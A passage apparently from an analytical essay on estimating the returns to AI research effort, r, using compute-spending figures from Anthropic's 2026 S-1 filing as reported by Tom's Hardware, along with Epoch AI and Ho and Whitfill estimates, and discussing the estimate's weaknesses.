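| Inference compute used for research | AI labour's share of effort | OpenAI's 100-fold rise in a share whose level is unknown |
| Yearly research spending, with a price index | Growth of effort as a whole | Spending estimates for several laboratories, with no series over time |
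| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of software efficiency | Scarce and uncertain estimates |

Collecting these figures would cost little. The main obstacle is commercial secrecy, but r depends only on growth rates and shares, so a laboratory could publish an index that starts at 100, together with each input's share of spending, without revealing any totals.

The most useful recent disclosure is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, the document that an American company submits before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware subtracts the cost of serving customers and the most that free use could have cost, and estimates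 that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $1.20 billion in the first period and at least $5.93 billion in the second.

That is roughly fivefold growth, or 1.6 log points. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in total compute spending lower, at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill also used a lower figure for OpenAI, 1.3 log points. If Anthropic's staff grew by 0.88 to 1.10 log points a year, compute has two thirds of the weight, and software efficiency triples each year, then r is about 0.8, before any correction for a fixed stock of chips.

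This estimate fails some of the checks too. The staff figures end in 2025, when the spending figures begin. The spending is also not adjusted for cheaper chips, and adjusting it would make compute growth faster and r lower. The $5.93 billion combines final training runs, trial runs and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If most of the increase went on final training runs, experiment compute grew more slowly and r is higher. If it went on running Claude as a researcher, part of the growth was in AI labour. Splitting the figure into these three parts would improve estimates of r more than another count of total staff would.
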